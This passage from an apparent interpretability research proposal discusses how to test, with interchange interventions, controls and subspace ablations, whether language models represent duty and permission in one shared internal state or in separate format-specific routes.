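| "Must one?": trivial duties and supererogatory acts | 76% | 68% | 8% |
| Random directions, all questions | 3% | 2% | 3% |

Model 1 shows the pattern that would be expected if it had a stable model of duty and permission. The swaps work in formats not used in the search, and on acts whose status as required, permitted or forbidden doesn't match how good they are.

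In Model 2, the swaps work only in the trained formats. This fits local consistency, but it also fits a shared status, because the search may have found a state close to the reply that just favours "yes" or "no", and a model with a shared status would have such states too. The investigator should repeat the search in earlier layers, using several formats at once and holding out a different one each time, and should also search in each format separately. If one subspace controls the ratings and another controls the yes/no answers, and no layer has a subspace that controls both, that is positive evidence of separate routes.

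The swaps in Model 3 seem to transfer how good an act is. Copying the status of donating a kidney into a question about returning a pen should change the answer to "Must one do it?" from yes to no, because the donation is optional. Copying its goodness should leave the answer at yes, because the donation is the better act. If Model 3 normally answers both questions correctly, something in the network must distinguish them, so the investigator should run a new search that includes some acts like these and test what it finds on the others.

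These percentages are less precise than they would be if the swaps were independent. A hundred test acts give 9,900 ordered pairs, but each act appears in 198 of them, so one badly chosen act can spoil many swaps. To estimate the uncertainty, she should resample acts and topics rather than individual swaps.

### Controls

The swap might copy the act itself instead of its status. Geiger and colleagues had a similar problem in another experiment, with a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. Their search found a state that represented two words, such as "dog" and "mammal", rather than whether one implies the other. The state had seemed to record that relation, and the swaps were 100% accurate.

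If the swap replaces "reading the email" with "returning the pen", instead of changing only whether reading the email is forbidden, each separate route will judge returning the pen and every answer will change as predicted. Local consistency would then look like a stable normative model. After a swap, the model should therefore still give the same answers to questions such as "Does this involve a computer?" A classifier that sees only the copied part of the state should also be unable to tell which forbidden act it came from.

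Other controls deal with properties that tend to accompany deontic status:

- *Sentiment.* The answers should follow the source act's status even when its description has the opposite mood.
- *Cue words.* The swap might follow a word, as the features that Liga and colleagues tested mostly did. A source such as "You must try the soup" should make the base act optional, although it contains "must".
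- *Supererogatory acts.* These need trivial duties alongside them, as in the swap between the kidney and the pen.
- *Untrained networks.* *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which a brain scan of a dead fish seemed to show social emotions. It warns that even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The investigator should run the whole search on such a network, scoring it by whether "yes" or "no" is more probable.

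She should then report how far the result exceeds these baselines. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), which studies how models keep different spaces of discourse apart, does this by counting only the effect beyond that of a cruder swap.

Researchers also need to test the experiment on models whose structure is known. They can use *interchange intervention training* to train a small model so that one chosen state plays the role of D, then train a second model with a separate component for each format. If the experiment can't distinguish these two models, we won't learn much from running it on a commercial chatbot.

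### Can any explanation fit any network?

Researchers often take high interchange accuracy as a sign that the network faithfully implements the explanation, as *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) does. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that this inference can be badly wrong. They prove that, under fairly weak conditions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, if the investigator may transform the hidden states in any reversible way. One of the conditions is that different prompts always produce different hidden states, so a complicated enough transformation can work rather like a lookup table, matching each prompt to whatever state gives the desired answer.

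Another test used language models that had to name the person receiving an object. With a flexible non-linear transformation, the swaps were 100% accurate even in networks with random weights, which can't do the task.

One reply is to allow only rotations, as standard distributed alignment search does. In the same experiments, rotations reached near-perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their success roughly followed the model's ability during training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring rotations. A network may also represent some things non-linearly, and a search limited to rotations would miss them.

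Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a better reply. They accept the theorem, but argue that an algorithm can fit a network without being a good explanation of it. A good explanation also predicts what the network will do in new circumstances. If a child can judge whether two pairs of pictures of shapes or faces show the same relation, we expect her to manage with arrows too. If she can't, we were wrong about what she had learned. The flexible transformations in the 2025 experiments failed this kind of test when the sentences used names that were absent from training. There is also evidence that good explanations help with prediction. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, found that internal variables with a causal role were better than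 other internal features at predicting whether a model would answer unfamiliar inputs correctly.

This is why the held-out formats matter. A transformation fitted to yes/no questions won't necessarily produce the right ratings. Even rotations need this check when the subspace is large. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) searched two versions of a model for the digit carried in addition. The selected subspaces took up about half of the hidden state, yet only 1.6% of the held-out swaps worked in one version and 12.5% in the other.

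### Parasite features

A search limited to linear transformations can still find a connection that the network never uses. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a deliberately absurd rule, that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("The woman next to the counter are"). No competent model follows this rule, but one direction in the hidden state distinguishes masculine from feminine subjects, and another controls whether the verb is singular or plural. By linking the two, the search found swaps in which the subject's gender controlled the verb. Rotations alone did this less well than rotations combined with a small linear transformation. But a second proof shows that, under stricter conditions, rotations alone can also find connections the network doesn't use.

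A parasite feature for duty might link two directions in the network. One would respond to forbidden acts but be used by nothing else in the network, and the other would make "yes" more likely. The feature would fail on "May one refrain?", where making "yes" more likely is the wrong effect. A parasite that used a general direction for approval instead could pass more of the tests.

Removing a subspace is a good way to check whether the model normally uses it. In Llama 3.1 8B, Sutter and colleagues found a subspace that seemed to carry the 1 in two-digit addition. Removing it lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly relied on it. If removing the subspace that supposedly encodes an act's status leaves the model's usual answers intact in every format, the swaps probably changed its answers through a subspace it doesn't normally use. The model might instead have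 a backup representation of the status.

The investigator can also check where ordinary hidden states lie. If the feature is genuine, the states for forbidden acts already lie in the region that produces the answers for forbidden acts. In the parasitic cases, all the ordinary states lay in a neutral region, and only the intervention moved them out of it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) raises the related worry that interventions can put a network into states it doesn't normally enter. A swapped state should therefore resemble one the model reaches on its own.

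### More than one good explanation

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, ask whether a network's behaviour has a unique explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to answer "yes" when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The network was small enough for them to check every circuit, meaning every part of it that might produce the behaviour alone. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, with an average of 536 valid interpretations each. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, both matched the network's states perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

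The number of explanations rose steeply with the size of the network but fell as the network learned more tasks, up to four. Language models are much larger and perform far more tasks, so it is hard to know what this implies for them. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits exist in real models too. They are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident, which is another reason to use acts about which the model answers confidently.

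The experiment doesn't need a unique explanation. The hypotheses differ on whether the formats share a state, not on where that state is, so the experiment could still decide between them if D were found in both layer 14 and layer 18. It could not if a shared variable and separate variables explained the results equally well. The investigator should therefore fit both explanatory models and compare them where their predictions differ, mainly in the held-out formats.

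### What each result would show

*Position* (2026) urges researchers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims, such as the assumption that a patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway. The investigator should state hers before the experiment and decide what counts as success. She might require 60% on every held-out test and less than 10% for random directions.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
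| Swaps succeed in held-out formats and on trivial duties and supererogatory acts; removing the subspace disrupts the answers in every format | Strong support for a stable normative model |
| Swaps succeed in held-out formats but fail on trivial duties and supererogatory acts, even after a new search that includes some of them | The formats share a scale of goodness, not a representation of duty |
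| Each format has its own subspace, removing it disrupts only that format, and no layer has a subspace that works for several | Strong support for local consistency |
| The yes/no questions share a subspace, but ratings and the draft rules do not | A partly shared representation; neither hypothesis is right as stated |
| Swaps succeed but also change what the model answers about the act's other properties | Undecided: the swap probably copied the act |
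| Swaps succeed, but removing the subspace changes nothing | Undecided: a parasite feature or a backup |
| An untrained network does equally well | Undecided: the search is too flexible |
| The search fails in every format | Undecided: the status may be non-linear, or in a place the search didn't cover |

A failed search therefore doesn't establish local consistency. The investigator has to find the separate routes and show that she can disrupt one without disrupting the others. If the first or third result appeared, retraining one norm would be a useful check, because it doesn't depend on the same search.

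### Closed models and models that reason first

The developers of the leading closed models would have to run the experiment themselves or give others access to the hidden states. Kamath and colleagues' work on Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that a developer can publish detailed internal studies of its own models. A developer that ran this experiment should use acts, formats and thresholds that outsiders fixed in advance.

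Without such access, researchers could run the experiment on many open models of different sizes and record which black-box tests best predict the outcome. If models that agreed across unfamiliar formats reliably had a shared state, the same agreement in a closed model would be stronger evidence of such a state than it is now. That inference would still assume that open and closed models work alike.

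A model that reasons at length may write "So this is forbidden" and then base its answer on that sentence. If the investigator swaps the hidden state just before the answer, the model can still read the verdict it wrote, so the swap may not change the answer even if the model has a stable internal model of duty and permission.

To deal with this, she can make the swap before the reasoning begins and let the model write new reasoning. If the swap works, both the reasoning and the answer should treat the act as obligatory. Alternatively, she can keep the written reasoning fixed and swap states within it. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) used fixed responses to study how a suggestion in the prompt affects a model. The results indicate that a representation of the suggestion stays active in the question and in filler words of the response, and that it affects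 the wording of the reasoning and sometimes the final answer. Something similar might be true of an act's status.

Methods for patching long reasoning are still at an early stage. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) patched states step by step and found that random states didn't reproduce the effect of real ones, but it used only 32 arithmetic problems. A sensible start would be to take models that can answer with reasoning switched off, find the subspace in that mode, and then test whether it still controls the verdict when the model reasons first.
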